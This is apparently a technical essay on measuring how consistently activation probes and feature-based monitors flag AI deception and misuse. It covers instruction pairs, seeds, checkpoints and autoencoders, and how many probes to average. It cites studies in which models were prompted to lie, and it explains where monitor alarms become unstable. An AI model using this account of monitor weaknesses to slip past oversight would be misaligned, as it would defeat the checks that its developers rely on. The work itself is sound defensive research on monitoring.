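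Studies of real ratings show that the facets matter, but their results differ on which matters most. Song and colleagues analysed 120 essays by 30 students, each marked by two people and seven language models. The models differed little in average severity but disagreed more than the people did about how to rank the students. Messing found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in an average safety rating and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Hardy and Kim crossed 16 models with three styles of prompt and studied rating error, defined as the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the pupils had learned. They estimated that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in that error, and concluded that the models shared most of their mistakes.

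These results do not transfer to probes. Prompt wording had almost no effect on Messing's judges, but the choice of instruction pair had a large effect on Natarajan and colleagues' probes. A judge's prompt instructs a model that is already trained, while an instruction pair determines a probe's training data, so there is no reason to expect the same variance components. Developers have to estimate them for their own monitor.

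### Why two or three checkpoints are not enough

The model component, estimated from only three models in the simulation, has the widest interval in Kishore's table, with an upper end more than 50 times the estimate. A developer who tests a monitor on three checkpoints would also get an imprecise estimate. Adding more interactions would not solve this, since Kishore's interval was this wide even with 120 requests.

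The approximate size of the problem follows from the number of versions alone. If checkpoint effects are normally distributed and other noise is negligible, the 95% interval for their variance depends on the estimate and the number of checkpoints, as follows:

| Checkpoints | Lower end, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | about 1,000 |
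| 3 | 0.27 | about 40 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

With two checkpoints, an estimated variance of 0.01 is compatible with a true value of 0.002 or 10. Even with ten instruction pairs, as in the illustrative study, the estimated variance component of 0.10 would have an interval from about 0.05 to 0.35.

Estimates of the combined effects can look more precise than they are. In Kishore's table, the interval for request × model is narrow because all 120 requests contribute to it. A study with three checkpoints might give an equally narrow interval for interaction × checkpoint, but only by assuming that future checkpoints will differ from one another about as much as those three did. That assumption fails if two of the three were minor updates and the next is a major one.

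Checkpoints are not a random sample either. A company releases them in sequence, usually building each on earlier work and making changes for specific reasons. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly argues that commercial and research interests determine which language models exist, so existing models do not represent all those that could have been built. Most developers also do not publish intermediate checkpoints or versions trained from other seeds, which prevents outside researchers from assembling a better sample.

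A developer with two or three checkpoints should treat them as fixed effects, run the same interactions through each, and report how far the scores moved. This describes the updates that have already happened but doesn't provide a variance estimate for predicting the effect of the next one, so the developer has to test the monitor again whenever the model changes.

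## What experiments show about seeds, datasets, prompts and features

Researchers have varied most of the facets in that design, but they usually varied only one or two at a time and measured the outcome with a summary such as AUROC. Their results suggest where a developer should look first, but do not give the variance components of a working monitor's scores.

### Two thousand deception probes

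Natarajan and colleagues came closest to a G study of probes. They trained 2,000 linear probes on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using different combinations of instruction pair, set of factual statements (which stood in for the model's replies), tokens to average over, and layer (20, 25 or 31). They then used an analysis of variance to split the differences in AUROC by source. They repeated the sweep on Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

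| Source of variance in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

In their explanation, the instruction pair determines which intent the probe learns to recognise, while the facts only supply content. A probe for overt lies should then work whether the lie is about whales or history. They advise developers to focus on defining the kind of deception they worry about rather than collecting more varied facts.

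The 2.5% for training facts is small because the twelve training sets compared were so alike. Nearly all were lists of about 200 short statements, differing in topic and logical form. Training data can matter much more than this. When the same researchers trained probes directly on 80% of each deception dataset and tested them on the rest, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, far above any probe trained on facts.

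### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

The project used 57 instruction pairs, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Sixteen target a particular kind of deception, such as white lies, concealment or invented sources. Seven are controls for behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking. The other 34 express the general contrast between honesty and deception in different words, such as "Always tell the truth" against "Always tell lies".

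Natarajan and colleagues tested these pairs on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. The generic honest-or-deceptive pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on a small validation set raised the mean to 0.721. Picking the best targeted pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The gains were uneven. On a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the generic probe already had an AUROC of 0.984, and the best targeted probe reached 0.985. On questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to lie, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the generic probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer, but the probe for overt lies did not.

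The 0.797 is an upper limit because the researchers chose each winner after seeing the results on the same data, so some of the apparent gain must be luck. If sixteen equally good probes had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best-scoring one would look about 0.05 better than it really was. To test how reliable the choice was, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose a winner on one half and checked its rank on the other. The winner came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, and finished in the top three 67% of the time. The choice is therefore much better than chance but not dependable. On one of the pressure datasets, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was only 0.20. The researchers report ranks on the second half but not AUROCs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.108 gain would remain.

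They also tried choosing a probe in advance to match the kind of deception. For each of the sixteen kinds, they had the model produce honest and deceptive replies, then tested every probe on them. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8. This favours matched probes, although the model was prompted to perform a named behaviour, with prompts much like those in the training pairs.

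### Why this is not yet a G study

The variance analysis uses a probe's AUROC as its outcome, but a G study of alarms needs the score of each interaction. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two instruction pairs that give different AUROCs on the same test set must rank some of the interactions differently. The interaction × pair component therefore cannot be zero. But the 70.6% does not measure the size of that component, or how far different pairs shift all the scores together.

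The shares also depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. If they had used closer paraphrases, whose effects on AUROC were half as spread out, the variance due to pairs would have fallen to a quarter, from 70.6 units to about 17.7. If the other 29.4 units stayed the same, the pair's share would have dropped to 38%. If they had instead included a real deception dataset among the training sets, the share for training data would probably have been much larger. The pairs in the sweep also weren't meant to be equivalent, since a pair about white lies can't replace one about forged evidence.

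The sweep's results also depend on the test data. According to the methods section, the AUROCs came from 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies from each of three datasets (a figure caption refers to the evaluation sets instead). At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.7 on one dataset has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Every probe was tested on the same replies, so a pair that happened to work well on them would score well at every layer and with every set of facts, and the analysis would attribute those scores to the pair rather than to the choice of replies.

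Natarajan and colleagues correlated the outputs of the targeted and control probes across all the evaluation replies and sorted the probes into clusters. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. Another six, including those for bluffing, concealment and overt lies, averaged 0.53. These are not reliability coefficients, because the probes in a cluster are supposed to detect different things, and pooling ten datasets mixes differences between datasets with differences between replies. Still, 0.53 should worry a developer who assumed that any sensible deception prompt would flag roughly the same replies. The 34 general rewordings would be a better test, but the published correlations do not cover them.

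### Seeds matter most when examples are scarce

Seed was not one of the four factors in the sweep. Elsewhere its effect on ordinary probes looks small, with the standard deviations in AUROC mentioned earlier falling below 0.02, but those probes had plenty of training data. A monitor for a rare danger may have only a few confirmed cases, and its performance then depends heavily on the seed that selects the training sample.

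Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on one to ten positive examples. They trained probes to detect spam from Gemma 2 9B's activations and to detect dishonest replies by Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged each result over ten seeds, each of which reshuffled the data. They mainly compared using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) with using only as many negatives as positives. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

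They also had GPT-4o mini write imitations of the real spam. Doubling the positives with these imitations helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding ten or twenty per real example made the probes worse on average, apparently because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style. Neither method is sure to help on unfamiliar data. When the researchers moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives improved AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

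"Reliable" in the paper's title means accurate on average. An average over ten seeds does not show whether two probes trained on different small sets of positive examples would flag the same messages, and there is reason to doubt that they would. One of the paper's probes compares each text with the average activation of the positive examples. The sampling variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of positives, so it is 100 times as large with three positives as with 300. Adding thousands of negatives does not reduce that part of the error.

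A developer who has five known cases and cannot draw five new ones can still estimate how much a probe's scores depend on the cases it was trained on. The developer trains five probes, each on a different four of the cases, and measures how far their scores differ on ordinary traffic. This takes very little compute, but it tends to understate the true variation because any two of the probes share three of their four positives.

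### Seed noise compared with changed data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, provide the most direct comparison between changing the seed and changing the training data. Their framework, ProbeDrift, tests probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, so the results apply to danger monitors only by analogy. They trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, and made the training data progressively less similar to the test data. They scored each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well it picks out unreliable answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

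One type of probe, a small neural network that reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations, was trained five times, each with a different seed. The table shows the mean ± standard deviation across seeds. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Probe and test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
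| Last layer, SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

Changing the data reduced performance more than changing the seed. In the first row, training on a different task reduced performance by 0.33, over three times the largest standard deviation across seeds in that row. But the seed mattered more as the test data became less like the training data, with the standard deviation rising from 0.03 to 0.10. This is probably because many settings of a probe's weights fit the training data about equally well, and they agree on similar data but disagree elsewhere. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, though the increase appears in all three rows.

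This means that a developer who estimates the seed component of the G study in the previous section on held-out examples from the training set will probably underestimate it for real traffic. A single run can also mislead. Stacey and colleagues' last-layer probe, trained on the mix of other datasets, originally scored 0.24 with one seed but averaged 0.08 across five.

Their results also suggest that the small shares for layer and token selection in the deception sweep may not hold more generally. Averaged over two models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 after training on a different task, while probes on the last layer fell from 0.52 to −0.05. Averaging over the reply's tokens was hardly better than using the last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57) but much better after training on a different task (0.25 against 0.09). Natarajan and colleagues did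 test on unfamiliar data, but the three layers they tried did not include the last. A reliability study can keep choices like these fixed if the developer first made them using data that differ from the training set.

### Features that change when the autoencoder is retrained

A feature-based detector has a second seed, the one used to train its sparse autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated this seed's effect by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model. All 96 used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each learned 16,384 features, each with a direction in activation space. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's (1 means the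 directions are identical).

About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at around 8% even after ten billion tokens.

Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The runs differed in how they divided that region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the real features. They confined 20 of the 100 features to a single plane and left the other 80 free. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs agreed on the plane itself more than expected by chance.

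The effect on a monitor may then depend largely on how many features its detector uses. A classifier that reads all of them could combine differently divided features into roughly the same signal, while one that keeps only the 16 most useful is less able to compensate. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment compared features without training detectors on them. Somewhat reassuringly, the unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them hardly affected the reconstruction of activations. But they were active on fewer than half as many tokens as the stable ones, and a rare danger could well show up in rarely active features.

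The size of the problem varies greatly between setups. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that three seeds shared fewer than 2% of features on Pythia-70M, a small model, under a stricter rule that also compared the weights that detect each feature. A penalty on large weights raised this to about 35% of the features still in use, but it left most features unused. In one configuration, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained, and the researchers suspect that much of the improvement comes from having a smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs and started a new autoencoder from the ones that reappeared most often, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Either method might help a monitor, but neither team tested whether alarms became more consistent.

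### Benchmarks for autoencoders

Developers usually choose an autoencoder by its benchmark scores, and those have a reliability problem of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one design, each with three seeds, and scored every run at nine points during training. This gave 108 results for each of 34 benchmark scores. Chanin then split the variance between the variant, the training seed and the snapshot, meaning the point in training. Here are five of the 34:

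| Benchmark score | Variant | Seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Accuracy of a one-feature probe, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Quality of automatic feature labels | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Removal of a spurious correlation, 10 features | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Accuracy of a one-feature probe, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The benchmarks are supposed to tell variants apart, so the variant is the object of measurement. Its share of the variance was clearly above chance for only seven of the 34 scores. The shares come from variances of averages, without the subtraction described in the previous section, so even pure noise would give the variant a share above zero. Chanin therefore used a cut-off of 20%. The individual percentages are imprecise because they come from three seeds and four rather similar variants. The snapshot share also includes real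 improvement during training, which is why it is so large for reconstruction error.

The two probe rows are the most relevant to monitors, because a probe on one feature is a very simple feature-based detector. The two benchmarks differ mainly in how they fit the probe and how many datasets they average over. The seed accounted for 71% of the variance with 5 datasets and 8% with 113. Repeated evaluations of a single fixed autoencoder had standard deviations of 0.009 with 5 datasets and 0.001 with 113. Averaging over many datasets is a sensible way to compare autoencoders, but a developer who will deploy one detector for one danger can't rely on the average, because differences that cancel out across 113 tasks may be large in any one of them.

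### Labels written by language models

Thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes a short label for each from examples of text that activate it. A second model then tests the label, for instance by using it to guess which new texts will activate the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording for autoencoders on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They also tried four scoring methods.

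Leaving aside differences between the features themselves, the design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 3% of the variance in scores, except under one method on Apertus-8B, where it reached 15%. Almost all the rest came from the pipeline. For the score based on predicting how strongly a feature activates, the random draw accounted for 50% on Pythia-160M and the source of texts for another 38%. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently scores distinguish features, was 0.86 for that same score across rewordings of a label and about zero across draws.

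That zero calls for some caution because the coefficient used for draws counts shifts of an entire draw as error, and the average score over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. But the ranking of features was also unstable. The top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict. One feature's scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though its labels were nearly identical in all five draws. Variation between text sources is harder to interpret, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia.

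None of this changes a monitor's alarms if the detector ignores the features' labels, as the detectors in the first section do. It matters when a person uses labels to pick a detector's features, or when a reviewer relies on a label to understand why a conversation raised an alarm. In both cases the developer should generate and test the labels on several draws and check each feature individually. Chanin's average label score varied by only 0.004 between repeated evaluations, but an average can be stable even when the scores of individual features are not.

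### What to replicate first

For a deception probe, the instruction pair should come first because it had the largest effect in both models. However, pairs that a developer considers equivalent may well differ less than the varied pairs in the sweep.

Many misuse monitors have no instruction pair because developers train them on labelled exchanges. For these monitors, the training dataset is the first concern. ProbeDrift gives good reason to worry about it, but the datasets it compares differ far more than two datasets built to the same specification would. Perhaps the most useful measurement missing from this literature is how much scores would change between two such datasets.

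Seeds are the next thing to vary, mainly because changing them takes little effort. Developers should draw a new training sample for each seed and include some test interactions that look unlike the training data. When there are only a handful of positive examples, choosing them should get as much care as choosing the instruction pair. A developer who intends to keep the same autoencoder can treat it as fixed, but one who may replace it should train the detector on at least two or three versions and compare the alarms, because the published work does not show how many would change.

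The evidence is thinnest for agents that plan and use tools and for languages other than English, neither of which Natarajan and colleagues covered. But a first study of individual scores would be fairly easy. The team has already collected about 3,000 replies for evaluation, and training a probe for each of its 34 general rewordings with five seeds would produce only 170 small classifiers.

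## Computing reliability coefficients and choosing how many probes to average

A D study can show how many probes the illustrative monitor should average. The invented variance components are still 0.50 for real differences between interactions and 0.50 for all sources of error combined. From here on, all 200 interactions are harmless.

### Relative and absolute error

Absolute error is the difference between an interaction's score and its universe score, so it includes every component except the one for interactions. Relative error leaves out the components that move all scores together, because those can't change the ranking. For a single probe:

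- relative error variance = 0.20 (interaction × pair) + 0.03 (interaction × seed) + 0.15 (residual) = 0.38
- absolute error variance = 0.38 + 0.10 (pair) + 0.01 (seed) + 0.01 (pair × seed) = 0.50

Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

- generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.38) = 0.57
- dependability coefficient: Φ = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50

Brennan interprets Eρ² as roughly the correlation to expect between two versions of a measurement, each with its own randomly drawn conditions. Two probes with different instruction pairs and different seeds should therefore correlate at about 0.57.

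The standard error of measurement is the square root of the absolute error variance, here 0.71, and has the same units as the scores. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* treats a score plus or minus one standard error as a 68% interval for the universe score, with "the usual caveats". For this probe the interval is ±0.71, and 0.71 is also the standard deviation of the universe scores. If the developer builds a new probe from scratch, the old and new scores both contain error, so the change in a conversation's score has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.71, or 1.0.

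### Why a fixed threshold calls for Φ

If every score shifts by the same amount, as with the model update in the first section, a reviewer who reads the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day will still read the same ones, but a monitor that blocks at a fixed threshold may block different ones. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction for people rating photographs. Raters who differ in severity can still pick out the highest-rated faces, but they need to agree on actual values if the researcher keeps only faces above a preset score.

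Eρ² is therefore the right coefficient for a daily top 100, and Φ for a fixed threshold. But if a developer resets the threshold after every retraining so that the monitor flags the same share of harmless traffic, this cancels most of the common shift, and Eρ² describes the monitor better than Φ.

Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, studied automated essay marking. Gui used six language models with frozen weights to turn essays into vectors, then trained four kinds of small scoring model on each language model's vectors, which is close to how a probe works. The 24 resulting combinations marked two essays by each of 300 exam candidates. For the average of all 24, Eρ² was 0.773 and Φ was 0.763. These values are almost the same because the combinations differed very little in overall severity.

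Gui then applied combinations trained on the 2000 exam to 78 candidates from 2001. Eρ² barely changed, at 0.769, but Φ fell to 0.533. The automated marks had shifted by an average of 1.64 points on a scale from 0 to 15, five times as much as the examiners' marks. The size of the shift depended on the kind of scoring model. The 0.533 is imprecise because it comes from 78 candidates with two essays each, but a developer who estimates Φ only on data resembling the training set could easily miss such a shift.

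### The intraclass correlation and the Spearman–Brown formula

Many papers report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. When only one facet varies, the "consistency" form of the single-measurement ICC equals Eρ² for one probe, and the "absolute agreement" form equals Φ for one probe.

In the earlier one-facet example, five probes with different seeds scored 200 interactions, and the components were 0.50 for interactions, 0.02 for seeds and 0.15 for the residual. The consistency ICC is 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 and the agreement ICC is 0.50/0.67 = 0.75. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of language models as graders, gives the formula for getting the agreement form straight from the mean squares:

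ICC = (2.65 − 0.15) / (2.65 + 4 × 0.15 + (5/200) × (4.15 − 0.15)) = 2.50/3.35 = 0.75

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the absolute-agreement and consistency forms. If the two values are nearly equal, there is little systematic shift between measurements, and if consistency is clearly higher, there is some shift. When a paper reports "an ICC of 0.77" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether such a shift is present.

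The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k measurements from the reliability r of one:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula explains why the two probes in the first section, which correlated at 0.62, had a combined alpha of 0.77. For the five seeds here, it predicts that averaging will raise Eρ² from 0.77 to 0.94.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that averaging k measurements divides all of the error by k. This is true with one facet, but Brennan shows that it can fail badly with two. In a Californian science assessment, students did five practical tasks and raters marked each one. With one rater, Eρ² was 0.70. By the formula, doubling the number of marks with a second rater should have raised it to 0.82, but it reached only 0.72 because most of the error came from the choice of tasks. Ten marks from ten tasks (Φ = 0.80) were also more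 dependable than fifteen marks from five tasks and three raters (Φ = 0.70).

### Ten seeds or five instruction pairs

A D study avoids this mistake by dividing each component by the number of conditions the monitor averages over. It divides components involving only pairs by the number of pairs, those involving only seeds by the number of seeds, and those involving both by the product of the two numbers. The variance for interactions stays at 0.50. The table compares one probe with two ways of averaging ten probes.

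| | One probe | One pair, ten seeds | Five pairs, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Seed | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Interaction × pair | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Interaction × seed | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Pair × seed | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Residual | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| **Absolute error variance** | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.096 |
| **Standard error** | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
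| **Eρ²** | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| **Φ** | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Averaging ten seeds of one pair raises Φ from 0.50 to 0.61. More seeds would hardly help, because they don't reduce the 0.30 of error that comes from the pair, so Φ cannot exceed 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. Using five pairs with two seeds each also takes ten probes, but it divides that 0.30 by five and raises Φ to 0.84. The developer should average over the facet that contributes the most error, here the instruction pair.

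To find how many pairs would give a Φ of 0.90, note that the absolute error variance can be at most 0.50/0.90 − 0.50 = 0.0556. With two seeds per pair and n pairs, the error is

0.02 + 0.38/n

where 0.02 is the seed error that extra pairs don't reduce, (0.01 + 0.03)/2. Ten pairs give 0.058, which is slightly too much, and eleven give 0.0545. So the monitor needs 11 pairs and 22 probes.

Fewer probes can reach the same reliability if they don't share seeds. The 0.02 remains because every pair uses the same two seeds. If each probe has its own pair and its own seed, averaging n probes divides all of the error by n, and Spearman–Brown is exact. Nine such probes have an error variance of 0.50/9 = 0.0556 and a Φ of 0.90. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, a US professional body, gives a similar example. Three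 essays with two raters each have a Φ of 0.68 if the same two raters mark every essay and 0.71 if each essay gets different raters. A crossed design is still better for the G study, but the deployed monitor doesn't need to reuse seeds.

Raising Φ takes many more probes as it approaches 1. If every probe uses a fresh pair and seed, this monitor needs nine probes for a Φ of 0.90, 19 for 0.95 and 99 for 0.99.

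### How far to trust the projection

A D study can only project error that the G study could detect. With only one instruction pair, the G study would have estimated the variance between interactions at 0.70 and the error variance of a single probe at 0.20. The projected Φ for ten seeds would then have been 0.70/(0.70 + 0.02), or 0.97. The same ten probes have a Φ of 0.61 when variation between instruction pairs is included. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one". The 0.97 is correct only if the developer never uses another wording.

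The components are also uncertain. The estimate of 0.10 for pairs came from ten pairs and had an interval from about 0.05 to 0.35. If the other components are right, reaching a Φ of 0.90 with two shared seeds could take from 10 to 18 pairs. A developer should report that range.

Since the 50 probes already exist, the developer can check the projection directly. One monitor can average the probes from five of the pairs and two of the seeds, and another can average those from the remaining five pairs and two different seeds. If the projection is right, their scores should correlate at about 0.88. Gui made a comparable check by going through the smaller combinations in the essay study. Reaching a Φ of 0.80 took 12 to 16 scoring combinations, depending on the type of essay, compared with the 10 to 15 that the formulas had projected.

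In published D studies of language-model ratings and essay marking, the choice of facet matters, although none of these studies concerns probes that detect danger. In Kishore's simulated ratings, repeating one prompt on one model five times raised Eρ² only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88. Messing used projections from a small pilot to allocate a fixed budget of model calls and roughly halved the error in estimated accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

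Developers also need to report the coefficient for the monitor they will run. Gui's average of 24 combinations had a Φ of 0.76, but the projected Φ for deploying just one of them was 0.43. The 0.43 is a lower bound, because the calculation counted the whole residual as error. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* likewise reports agreement for a single grading pass, because "nobody grades three times in production".

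### How the test set inflates a coefficient

Like any reliability ratio, Eρ² and Φ rise when the test set is more varied. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) gives the example of a psychological test that looks less reliable among university students than among their age group as a whole. The test is equally noisy in both groups, but the students differ less from one another.

Monitors are especially prone to this because researchers tend to test them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If the group averages differ by 4 in a balanced test set, the difference adds 0.25 × 16 = 4.0 to the variance between interactions, by the earlier formula h(1 − h)d². The universe-score variance rises from 0.50 to 4.50, and the Φ of a single probe from 0.50 to 4.50/5.00, or 0.90. The table assumes equal error variance in both groups.

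| Harmful share of test set | Φ, one probe | Φ, one pair, ten seeds | Φ, five pairs, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

All three monitors look excellent on the balanced set, and the choice between seeds and pairs seems trivial there. The 0.90 shows that the probe consistently gives harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. But it indicates very little about whether a particular harmless user would be blocked again after retraining, and nearly all users in deployment are harmless. The standard error for a single probe is 0.71 in every row, which is a good reason to report it next to any coefficient.

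Some researchers guard against this. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* leaves two reference answers out of its agreement statistics because they are so easy to tell apart that including them would inflate the result. Gui computed Φ separately for three groups of essays, sorted by how unpredictable their vocabulary was. Φ fell from 0.88 in the most predictable group to 0.84 in the least, while the average marking error was 1.63 or 1.64 points in every group. A developer could compute Φ separately for ordinary requests and borderline security questions, where I expect larger differences than Gui found.

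### The cut-score index Φ(λ)

Brennan and Kane introduced another version of Φ in 1977 for tests with a pass mark. It takes account of where the threshold λ lies relative to the mean score μ:

Φ(λ) = (σ²(i) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(i) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance)

When the threshold is at the mean, Φ(λ) equals Φ. As the threshold moves away from the mean, the squared distance between them counts as signal and Φ(λ) rises. In Brennan's analysis of the science assessment, Φ is 0.67, and Φ(λ) is 0.78 with an assumed mean of 2.5 and a pass mark of 3. This makes some sense for an exam, because a moderate error seldom changes who passes if most candidates are far from the pass mark.

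The index looks like a natural choice for a monitor with a fixed threshold, but it is misleading when the danger is rare. Most traffic is harmless, and a tolerable false-positive rate requires a threshold far above the average score. For the single illustrative probe:

| Distance from mean to threshold | Φ(λ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

At a distance of 3, the probe would flag about one harmless conversation in 740 if scores were normally distributed. A second probe with its own pair and seed would flag, on average, about 6% of those conversations, despite the Φ(λ) of 0.95. Even a monitor whose scores are pure noise with a variance of 1, and whose Φ is therefore 0, has a Φ(λ) of 0.90 when the threshold is 3 above the mean. Φ(λ) mostly reflects how rarely the monitor flags ordinary traffic, and any monitor with a high threshold will rarely flag it.

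The standard error for interactions that score close to the threshold is more useful, since their outcomes could change. The developer can estimate it by running the G study on a sample of these interactions. The developer should choose the sample by average score across many probes, because choosing by one probe's scores would favour interactions on which that probe happened to err.

### What averaging costs

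Nobody appears to have published measurements of the compute needed to run averaged activation probes, but rough arithmetic suggests it is tiny. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations per token. If its activations have 4,096 entries, a linear probe adds about 8,000 operations, and 22 probes add about 180,000, or 0.001% of the total.

Often the extra cost is zero. If the probes are linear, read the same layer and use mean pooling, the average of their scores before the sigmoid is

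(w₁·x + b₁ + … + wₙ·x + bₙ)/n = w̄·x + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and constants. The developer can store one probe with those averages and discard the rest. This doesn't work if each probe takes the maximum over tokens before the scores are averaged, because different probes may peak at different tokens.

Averaging over sparse autoencoders takes more compute. An encoder with 32,768 features, the size Goodfire used, takes about 270 million operations per token at this activation length, or 1.7% of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model, so ten encoders would add 17%.

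Most of the extra work comes before deployment. Someone has to write the additional instruction pairs and check that they are equivalent, and the model has to process the training texts again under each pair. The averaged monitor also needs its own threshold. With five pairs and two seeds, the standard deviation of scores falls from 1.00 to 0.77, so a threshold chosen for a single probe would flag fewer conversations, including fewer harmful ones.

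### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging can't remove an error that all the probes share, such as one caused by a misleading cue in their training data. It also can't remove the effect of a model update, because all the probes read activations from the same model checkpoint.

Averaging did not remove the preference for long answers that Kishore built into the simulated ratings either. Scores averaged over four prompts and three models had an Eρ² of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, but they still rose by 0.23 points relative to the human ratings, on a six-point scale, for each standard deviation of extra length.

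Averaging can even weaken a monitor if the instruction pairs aren't interchangeable. If sixteen probes each target a different kind of deception, and a reply raises one probe's score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.25. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes matched to a known kind of deception often beat the generic probe, so a developer worried about several kinds would do better to average rewordings within each kind and give each kind its own alarm.

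## Setting the alarm threshold and testing whether alarms repeat

Averaging probes makes scores more consistent, but a user notices only whether the monitor raises an alarm. The developer still has to choose a threshold and decide what counts as one alarm. They also have to check whether a retrained monitor would flag the same cases, because two monitors can rank traffic in roughly the same order and still share few alarms.

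### Why a stable ranking can give unstable alarms

The correlation between two monitors' scores is calculated over all their traffic, most of which scores far below the threshold. Alarms come only from the highest scores, which are high partly because the monitor's error happened to raise them. A retrained monitor makes different errors, so its scores for the same conversations tend to be closer to the average. Suppose two monitors have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5. Conversations exactly at the first monitor's 1% threshold score 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, but on the second monitor they average only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

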